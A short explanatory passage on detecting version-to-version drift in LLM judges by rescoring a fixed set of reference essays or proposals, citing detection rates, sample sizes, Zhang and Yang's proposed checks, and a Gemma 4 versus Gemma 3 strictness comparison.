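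Repeated checks are easier with an LLM judge because it can't remember the reference cases, so a developer can use the same set for years, whereas a trial team needs new recordings for its raters. Rescoring 20 essays with the old and new versions would have detected four of Sunkavalli's five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 gradings, first for scores bunched on one value, then for changes in the ranking, and finally for a shift in the average.

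The reference cases have to resemble the real ones. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's reference set, half of which they built to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. On ordinary proposals, the difference was 0.11, which could be due to chance.
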